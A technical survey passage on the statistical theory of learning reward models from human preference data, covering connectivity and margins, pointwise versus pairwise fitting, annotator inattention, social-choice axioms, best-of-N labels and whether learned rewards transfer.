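For data that fit the Bradley-Terry model, Pukdee and colleagues bound how often the learned scores put two responses in the right order. The bound depends on the margin and on connectivity. The margin is the true score gap between the two responses, and the order is correct if the estimated gap is off by less than the margin. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons link the responses in the test.

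Connectivity matters because some errors in a reward model don't affect its predictions on the training pairs. Suppose annotators compare polite refusals with each other and detailed answers with each other, but never compare a refusal with an answer. A reward model could then add 10 to the score of every refusal without changing any prediction on the training pairs. Connectivity is defined using a ratio, calculated for every two score functions that the model could represent. The numerator is how much their score gaps differ on the training pairs, and the denominator is how much the functions differ on the test responses after removing any constant shift for each prompt. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio, so it is zero in this example.

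If a single prompt has 16 responses, each with its own score, connectivity depends only on how often each pair is compared. Comparing all 120 pairs equally often gives a connectivity of about 2.1. If annotators compare only neighbours in a chain (first with second, second with third and so on), connectivity falls to 0.04. The bound on the squared error is then about 52 times as large for the same number of comparisons, because the gap between the two ends of the chain is the sum of 15 estimates.

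With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on test pairs is at least

(share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D·C/(k²·λ),

where λ is now the connectivity, D is a constant, and C depends on the richness of the class of score functions and the number of comparisons. The bound holds for every positive k, so an analyst can use whichever value gives the best result. The term D·C/λ bounds the mean squared error of the gaps, and dividing it by k² bounds the share of pairs whose error is k or more. For example, if the mean squared error is at most 0.01 and 90% of test pairs have margins of at least 0.5, accuracy is at least 90% − 4% = 86%. If connectivity falls to a quarter of its value, the second term rises to 16% and the guarantee falls to 74%.

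This bound covers neural networks as well as linear scores, but it is much looser than the linear rate. The part of C that depends on δ shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, whereas halving the squared error under the linear rate takes only twice as many. C also contains a factor that grows quickly with the range of the scores, from about 10 if they lie between −1 and 1 to about 22,000 if they lie between −5 and 5. When two scores are far apart, it is easy to tell which response is preferred but hard to estimate the gap, because nearly everyone chooses the same response whether the gap is 9 or 10.

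In another experiment with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the true ranking but spaced the scores evenly, so that no two were very close. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, but helped less with more data. They also varied how good the rejected responses tended to be. When these responses were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good, connectivity was low because the data covered few of the possible comparisons. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not ensure good accuracy, and choosing the rejected responses to maximize it helped only when the margins were already large enough.

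### Four training sets and one test

Pukdee and colleagues then applied these ideas to four public preference datasets. For each dataset, they used 10,000 comparisons to train a linear reward model on features from a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four reward models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
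|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, so they are a poor match for general instructions. Both have larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity, and they give lower accuracy. UltraFeedback also has larger margins and lower connectivity than SHP, but it gives the best accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a good reward model needs both large margins and high connectivity.

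With only four datasets, it is hard to separate the effects of connectivity and margin. PKU-SafeRLHF also doesn't fit the pattern, because its accuracy is no lower than HH-RLHF's even though it has about a quarter of the connectivity and a slightly smaller margin. In addition, the margins are computed from the learned scores, while the theorem is about the true scores. A model can have large learned margins because it is overconfident.

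The connectivity figures are hard to interpret too. If training and test pairs came from the same distribution, connectivity would in theory be 1. UltraFeedback's training pairs should come close to this, but their measured connectivity is only 0.0009, probably because the calculation takes the worst of thousands of directions using a limited sample. The figures may therefore reflect sample size as much as how well the datasets match.

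The test labels in this experiment came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, rather than from people, so an accuracy of 82.2% means that the trained model matched Skywork's labels on 82.2% of pairs. Relabelling gives all four datasets a common standard, so the experiment can show which of them best reproduces that standard, but not which best predicts what people prefer. UltraFeedback's original labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so its lead may partly reflect similarity between GPT-4's ratings and Skywork's labels. Even a model with high accuracy against human labels could still have the high regret described in the previous section.

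Connectivity may be most useful in practice as a warning. Anyone can calculate it for a linear score before training, without knowing the true rewards. If it is low for linear scores, it is at least as low for any larger class that includes them.

### Ratings or differences

Developers sometimes have a numerical rating for each response, from a person or another model. They can fit a reward model to the ratings themselves or to the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* shows when each method is better.

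Differences help when something about the prompt affects all of its ratings. In this example, a longer answer is always better than a shorter one to the same prompt, but raters are harsher on the hard prompt:

| Prompt | Answer length | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 8 |
| Easy | 2 | 9 |
| Hard | 5 | 3 |
| Hard | 6 | 4 |

A straight line fitted to the four ratings has a slope of about −1.1 points per unit of length, so it scores the worse answer higher for both prompts. The differences within each prompt give the correct slope of +1. Bradley-Terry training depends only on reward differences within a prompt, so shifts in ratings between prompts don't affect it, and it leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt.

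Fitting differences has the disadvantage of discarding comparisons across prompts. If 99% of the responses to every prompt are equally polite, few differences reveal the value of politeness. Ratings can still reveal it if politeness varies from prompt to prompt. Fitting differences can therefore increase the variance of the estimates, whereas fitting ratings can bias them.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* proves bounds that reflect this trade-off for linear scores. With N ratings in total, d features and noise of variance σ², both methods have a squared error of roughly σ²d/N, provided there are enough prompts. If a prompt effect lies outside the model, the bound for ratings also includes an error that doesn't vanish with more data. The bound for differences avoids this error, but its 1/N² term can be much larger than the corresponding term for ratings when informative differences are rare.

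A simulation varied both factors. Each prompt had eight possible responses in two groups of four, and the true reward depended only on the prompt and the group. The data for each prompt came mainly from one group. The table shows the regret from fitting ratings minus the regret from fitting differences, so positive numbers mean that fitting differences worked better. The size of the prompt effect is relative to the typical size of the true reward.

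| Share of responses from the other group | No prompt effect | Prompt effect of 0.5 | Prompt effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

With no responses from the other group, the differences contain only noise, and ratings are far better. When even 2% of responses come from the other group, ratings are only slightly better if there is no prompt effect, and differences are much better if the effect is strong. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can train on a weighted mix of the two losses and choose the weights by testing on held-out prompts. In the simulation, this came close to the better method except in the first row, where the problem couldn't be detected from the held-out differences either.

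The paper also compared the methods on responses from a language model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models rated them. Linear scores were trained on 800 of the prompts and used to pick the best response to each of the other 200. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, fitting differences gave lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64, it did not consistently lower regret.

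A project with human raters would rarely collect 64 ratings for each of 800 prompts, or 51,200 in total. The ratings also came from reward models, which don't have the moods or shifting standards of human raters, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the prompt effects are in human ratings.

In a smaller test, models trained by the two methods guided a search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. The second method learned only from which of two steps had the higher rating, not from the size of the difference. With a linear score, it solved 16 problems and the first method solved 15. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and the first solved 10. Each figure comes from a single run, so these differences could easily be chance.

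## Which results carry over to human feedback

The theorems about bundles assume that every option is a set of known items, that values have a true zero, and that one truthful person provides all the labels. The data used to train a chatbot's reward model usually violates all of these assumptions. Some results still hold because their proofs need only weaker assumptions.

### Responses are not bundles

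A chatbot's response is text and isn't built from a fixed list of n items. Treating it as a set of sentences would mean ignoring their order and assuming that merging two good answers produces one at least as good as either. Diminishing returns would also be a poor assumption, because sentences can be complements. In a set of assembly instructions, for example, each step is worth more when the other steps are there.

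The factor of √n has no counterpart for responses because it comes from a geometric fact about functions on subsets, and nothing similar guarantees that a linear score is close to a person's true value for a text. The landmark algorithm compares every training bundle with the same reference bundles, but annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt would need its own landmarks.

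Results for additive functions carry over to linear reward models, which have the same form but use d features of any value in place of n items that are either present or absent. About d/ε noise-free comparisons of random pairs are therefore enough to predict most others. Results for interactions among a few items also carry over if products of features are added as extra features. But each product needs its own weight, and 2,048 features have about 2.1 million pairwise products.

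### Ensembles of models

Sometimes the option is a set, as when a company runs several AI models on each task and uses the best answer. *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (Neoh, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose k models out of m for this purpose. If every answer is either right or wrong, an ensemble's value is the share of tasks that at least one of its models solves. This is a coverage function, with tasks in place of shows, so diminishing returns follow from the definition without any assumption about people.

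The data are also richer than in the earlier set-up, where the learner sees only the total values of random bundles. A tester who records which models solve each task can calculate how well every possible ensemble would have done, including untried ones. This avoids the obstacle to optimizing from random bundles. About 3,100 random tasks are enough to choose 3 models out of 100 that come within 10 percentage points of the best trio, with 95% confidence. That figure includes the constants, but all 100 models must attempt every task, which means checking about 310,000 answers.

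Neoh and colleagues reduce the number of checks with a greedy method that tests new models only on tasks the current ensemble fails. If the ensemble already solves 90% of tasks, a model that solves half of the rest adds 5 percentage points, whatever its answers to the other 90%. The method keeps the usual greedy guarantee of about 63% of the best value, minus ε. In the worst case, the number of checks any method needs still grows like m/ε².

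This structure no longer holds when people can only say which model's answer is better on each task. Neoh and colleagues then score an ensemble by the share of tasks on which its best answer beats its hardest rival, the outside model it beats least often. Suppose people rank four models' answers, from best to worst, as X, B, Y, A on half of the tasks and Y, A, X, B on the other half. A alone never beats Y, and B alone never beats X, so each scores 0. Together they beat X on half of the tasks and Y on the other half, so they score 50%. Adding B to an empty ensemble gains nothing, but adding it to A gains 50 percentage points, which violates diminishing returns.

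Averaging over rivals with fixed weights restores diminishing returns. If X and Y count equally, A and B score 25% each and 50% together. An ensemble can score well on average and still usually lose to one rival, so Neoh and colleagues repeatedly shift weight towards such rivals. Their guarantee covers a random choice among several ensembles of size k, or one larger ensemble that combines them, but not a single ensemble of size k.

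In experiments on question answering and a general benchmark, picking the individually strongest models could work poorly because they tended to solve the same tasks. The feedback came from benchmark scores, so these experiments don't test whether people's ratings of sets show diminishing returns. Such a test would have to separate how much people value a set from the limits of the rating scale. If three suggestions earn 5 out of 5, a fourth can't raise the rating, however useful it is. The value of a set may also depend on more than its best member. Neoh and colleagues mention a scientist who gets one correct hypothesis along with several wrong but plausible ones.

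### Scores without a true zero

The separation factor α in comparison learning is a ratio of values, and ratios need a true zero. Bundles have one, because an empty bundle is worth nothing, but Bradley-Terry scores are fixed only up to a constant. Adding a constant to the streaming viewer's values changes every ratio:

| Constant added | Score of B | Score of AC | Ratio | Pairs of bundles, out of 21, that differ by a factor of at least 1.5 |
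|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 2.67 | 14 |
| 10 | 13 | 18 | 1.38 | 2 |
| 100 | 103 | 108 | 1.05 | 0 |

All three rows predict the same choices, including a 99.3% chance that the viewer picks AC over B, but a guarantee with α = 1.5 covers two-thirds of the pairs in the first row and none in the last. PMAC learning has the same problem because subtracting more than 3 makes B's value negative.

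Subtracting the same constant from every value preserves diminishing returns, because their definition involves only differences between values, but it can break subadditivity. If A is worth 6, B is worth 3 and AB is worth 7, subtracting 3 from each leaves A at 3, B at 0 and AB at 4, so the pair is now worth more than the sum of its parts.

Separation by a fixed difference avoids the problem. The earlier algorithm for this criterion relied on bundles drawn uniformly at random, but the margin in the accuracy bound from Pukdee and colleagues serves the same purpose for reward models. A developer could also exponentiate the scores, so that a constant shift becomes a change of scale and leaves ratios intact. A ratio of 10 between two responses then means that 91% of people prefer the better one. But the exponentiated scores no longer have diminishing returns, because B adds about 19 to the empty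 bundle and 693 to A.

### Labels from inattentive people

Under Bradley-Terry, a vote close to 50–50 means that two options are almost equally good. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers another explanation, that people may not notice the difference. Two answers about a medicine might be identical except that one gives a dangerous dose. If few annotators check the dose, the vote will be close even though one answer is much worse.

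In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their true values, multiplied by an attention level, plus a default. Bradley-Terry is the special case where attention is always 1 and the default is always 0. In the following example, adapted from Xing, every default is 0, and responses P, Q and R have true values of 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Share choosing the better response |
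|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| P and R | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Q and R | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair appears equally often and each response has its own score, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their total share of wins. That total is 1.20 for P and 1.28 for Q, so training wrongly puts Q first, with scores of 1.11 for Q, 0.98 for P and 0 for R. More data of the same kind would make the wrong ranking more certain.

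A richer reward model can't fix this. Xing proves that for any proposed true values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Even when attention is known and there are no defaults, low attention increases the number of labels needed. If the true difference is 1, finding the better option with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

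When attention is uneven, the score gaps implied by the votes usually no longer sum to zero around a cycle. Xing looked for this in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two language models' answers. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can represent was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes with no real cycles. Chance alone would produce a share that high less than 1% of the time.

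However, the misfit is small, about 0.003 bits per vote, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. It also became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Inattention is only one possible cause, since the votes combine many people and prompts.

Recording response times as well as labels could help. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, Xing found that each choice revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was. Response times were more informative, at 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The experiment tested perception, so response times may be less informative when people compare long chatbot answers.

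### Labels from people who disagree

Even attentive people can want different things, and a reward model that pools their answers has to weigh one person's preferences against another's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so Bradley-Terry training puts red first. Social choice theorists call this way of counting the Borda count.

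If nobody had asked about green, blue would have won. Everyone ranks green directly after red, so green acts like a slightly worse copy of red and gives red extra wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the weaknesses that reward models inherit from the Borda count. A dataset with many slightly worse versions of one answer could favour that answer in the same way.

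The Borda count does at least respect unanimity. If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher, a property known as Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that linear reward models can violate even this. Their result covers Bradley-Terry training and a broad family of other convex losses. In a small example based on their construction, two people value the sum of detail and warmth, while a third only wants less detail:

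| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the first two people | Value to the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Everyone prefers response 4 to response 3. But if all three people compare every pair, Bradley-Terry training gives a weight of about 0.35 to detail and 0.18 to warmth, which puts response 4 slightly below response 3. The mistake hardly matters for this pair, because the two responses are almost identical. However, the same weights would also rank a new response with detail −2 and warmth 3 below response 3, although everyone would clearly prefer the new one.

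*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains that pairs with large feature differences have more influence on the weights. Here, the unanimous pair has a tiny difference, so the disputed pairs almost entirely determine the weights. A more flexible reward model does not solve this in general, since Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer.

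Changing the data works better. If the differences between compared responses cover all directions in feature space equally and have the same length, a linear reward model respects unanimity in every direction, including those that don't appear in the data. The theorem applies only if at least two people have different preferences. A developer can equalize the lengths by rescaling the differences, and this alone corrects the example. Covering all directions equally is much harder, and even then the model may contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

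Ge, Halpern and colleagues propose a different voting rule that respects both unanimity and consistent majorities. It gives priority to responses that beat the most others by majority vote, but chooses only among rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect unanimity. They also prove that no linear rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the majority's choice on each pair.

How much these failures matter depends on who is voting and how many labels each pair receives. Unanimous preferences are rare among thousands of annotators, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) credit Xiao and colleagues with a 2025 proof that reward fitting follows the majority when a single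 person labels each pair.

Dong and colleagues study how a reward model's features affect disagreement. They split the loss into a part due to responses that the features can't tell apart and a part due to preferences that no scores can represent. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they expose more preference cycles. Dong and colleagues conclude that an intermediate number of features can be best, and they often find this in experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers.

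With unlimited data and no limit on the scores, extra features can't increase the lowest possible loss, since the model can ignore them. In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle in which two-thirds of people prefer each response to the next. The best reward gives all three the same score with either set of features, so the total loss is the same. If an intermediate number of features works best, the cause must be limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

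Another approach lets the reward function differ between people. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a mixture of a few typical preferences, which the model learns from everyone's data, so a new user's labels only have to determine their mixture. With two typical preferences, 10 labels per new user gave 91.6% accuracy, close to the 92.8% for users in the training data. However, the dataset defined one group as preferring longer summaries and the other as preferring shorter ones. This made the test easy, because a few labels can settle which group someone belongs to, and real preferences may not be so simple.

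People who disagree may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If a reward model averages everyone's answers, someone who wants slightly more warmth can gain by always choosing the warmest response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Kleine Buening and colleagues' Median-of-MLEs method, which approximately removes this incentive. One person who exaggerates can shift an average a lot but a median only a little.

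### Labels from best-of-N selection

Argmax choices have a close counterpart in human feedback. A developer draws N responses from a base model, a person picks the best, and the developer pairs that response with a rejected one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what Bradley-Terry training recovers from such pairs, assuming that the person always identifies the best response.

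If the rejected response is a separate random draw from the base model, the earlier result for independent draws applies, so a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of being the best of N to its base probability. If there are no ties, the probability of being the best is F^N − (F⁻)^N, where F is the fraction of the base model's responses that are no better than this one and F⁻ is the fraction that are strictly worse. The table gives the resulting scores for the viewer's seven bundles, with all bundles assumed equally common and A's score set to 0.

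| Bundle | True value | Score with N = 2 | Score with N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | −1.95 | −10.98 |
| B | 3 | −0.85 | −5.44 |
| BC | 5 | −0.34 | −2.24 |
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 7 | 0.25 | 1.71 |
| AC | 8 | 0.45 | 3.08 |
| ABC | 9 | 0.62 | 4.24 |

The scores rank the bundles correctly, but the gaps between scores bear little relation to the gaps between true values. B is worth 1 more than C, and ABC is worth 1 more than AC, yet with N = 8 the score gaps are about 5.5 and 1.2. The scores depend only on a bundle's rank, on N and on how common the bundles are, so the cubed values would give the same table. If a developer trained a policy on these scores with the usual KL penalty and λ = 1, the best policy would imitate best-of-N selection from the base model.

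Developers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates as the chosen one, either at random or by picking the worst. The chosen response is then always better, so training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap in score between every chosen response and its rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the scores have a fixed limit, the learned gaps approach those for independent draws as N grows.

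A larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because it concentrates the data on comparisons with the best responses. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8, but larger N did better when data were scarce. In a test with responses from a language model, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

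Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger N when labels are scarce, but this saves work only if people can pick the best response at a glance, as they might with images. In a tournament, finding the best of 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 judgments, compared with 8,192 for N = 2. The paper says a tournament needs only about log₂N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds.

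Developers can also change which responses the base model produces. The margin between two responses grows when more of the other responses fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, accuracy improved most when the researchers added more low-scoring responses, which probably helped separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. The labels in these tests came from a reward model, so they don't include the errors human labelers make through inattention.

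### Learning to pick an acceptable response

Assuming diminishing returns is one way to limit the class of possible value functions. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* identifies exactly which classes are small enough to learn. The learner trains on responses marked good or bad, then tries to pick a good response from several candidates that a base model generates.

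The paper proves that a class of reward functions is learnable in this sense if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list of prompts, each with two responses, that the class can shatter. The class shatters a list if, for every way of choosing one response from each pair, some reward function in the class makes all the chosen responses good and all the others bad.

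The alignment dimension can be much smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose every prompt has a cautious response that is always good and a bold response that is good for some prompts, without any pattern. A learner can't predict whether the bold response to a new prompt is good, so the VC dimension is infinite. But no reward function makes a bold response good and the cautious one bad, so the alignment dimension is 0. The learner can pick the cautious response whenever it is among the candidates. If all the candidates are bold, the bold response is almost certainly good, because a large enough group of candidates nearly always contains a good one.

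A reward model that fits the training data perfectly might still rate both a good and a bad response to a new prompt as good, and a tie-break could then select the bad one. The paper's algorithm learns from the partial comparisons described earlier, then runs a tournament among the candidates and returns the response with the most wins. If every comparison between a good and a bad response is correct, each good response beats all the bad ones, while a bad response can beat only other bad ones and so has fewer wins.

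If at least a fifth of the base model's responses to each prompt are good, 15 candidates are enough for ε = 10%. With an alignment dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 29,000 training prompts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound grows with the square of the number of candidates because the learner can make a mistake on any pair of them.

Diminishing returns alone do not keep the alignment dimension small. Suppose a bundle is good if its value is at least 10. With 20 items, let a bundle's value be its size if it has fewer than ten items, and 10 if it has more than ten. Each bundle of exactly ten items can independently be worth either 9.5 or 10 without violating diminishing returns. So either bundle can be the good one in each of the earlier 92,378 pairs of ten-item bundles, and the alignment dimension is at least 92,378.

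The theorem does not cover ordinary human comparisons. It needs correct labels showing whether each response is good, and it assumes that the true reward is in the class. The paper leaves learning from real-valued preferences as an open problem.

### Whether human values are low-dimensional

Most of the bounds for linear rewards grow with the number of features, so it matters how many features human values depend on. The online post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that AI systems can learn human values only because evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of signals. It uses Abbeel and Ng's bound for learning from demonstrations. With 1,000 features and tasks of about 100 steps, the bound is about 20 billion demonstrations, and with 10 features it is roughly 200 times lower.

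These numbers don't show that complex values are unlearnable, because Abbeel and Ng's bound gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and fewer might be enough. Learning from comparisons may also take far less data. Ignoring constants, the linear rate from the previous section gives about 100,000 comparisons for 1,000 features and a gap error of 0.1.

The post also cites studies in which a few directions inside a language model account for much of its learned preferences. One commenter objects that a model probably also has a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien with one number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the model already represents what an elephant is. Similarly, a reward model may need few comparisons to learn weights for existing features, but learning those features took a huge amount of text. The low dimension depends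 on the features, so it doesn't mean that human values are simple.

The post suggests a test of whether values depend on only about 10 features. If they do, predictions of a person's choices should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. This plateau would be only weak evidence, because it could also occur if the remaining errors came from inattention or if the questions covered only a few topics. The sparse reward models in the previous section used more features as the data grew, which is evidence against such a small number but doesn't settle the question.

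### Which results transfer

| Result | Status for human feedback | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Two value functions that generate the same data are indistinguishable | Transfers as a theorem | Holds for any kind of option and label |
| Additive functions need about n/ε noise-free comparisons | Transfers as a theorem | Holds for linear scores with d fixed features in place of n items, if new pairs resemble the training pairs |
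| The greedy algorithm gets about 63% of the best coverage | Transfers as a theorem | Holds for ensembles of models whose answers are right or wrong |
| Choices of the best option reveal an order but not values | Transfers as a warning | Best-of-N scores have the right order under ideal conditions, but their gaps depend on N and the base model |
| Some classes are too irregular to learn from random examples | Transfers as a warning | The matroid construction needs bundles, but reward classes with infinite alignment dimension are also unlearnable |
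| Accurate predictions can still lead to bad decisions | Transfers as a warning | The proofs for bundles don't apply to text, but reward models have similar failures |
| Factor of about √n from values or comparisons | Does not transfer | Needs subsets of n items and a true zero |
| Better factors for low curvature | Does not transfer | Needs the value that each item adds to a set |
| Values cluster when items enter bundles independently | Does not transfer | Sentences and features do not occur independently |
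| Learning values from purchases at quoted prices | Does not transfer | Annotators rarely face prices |
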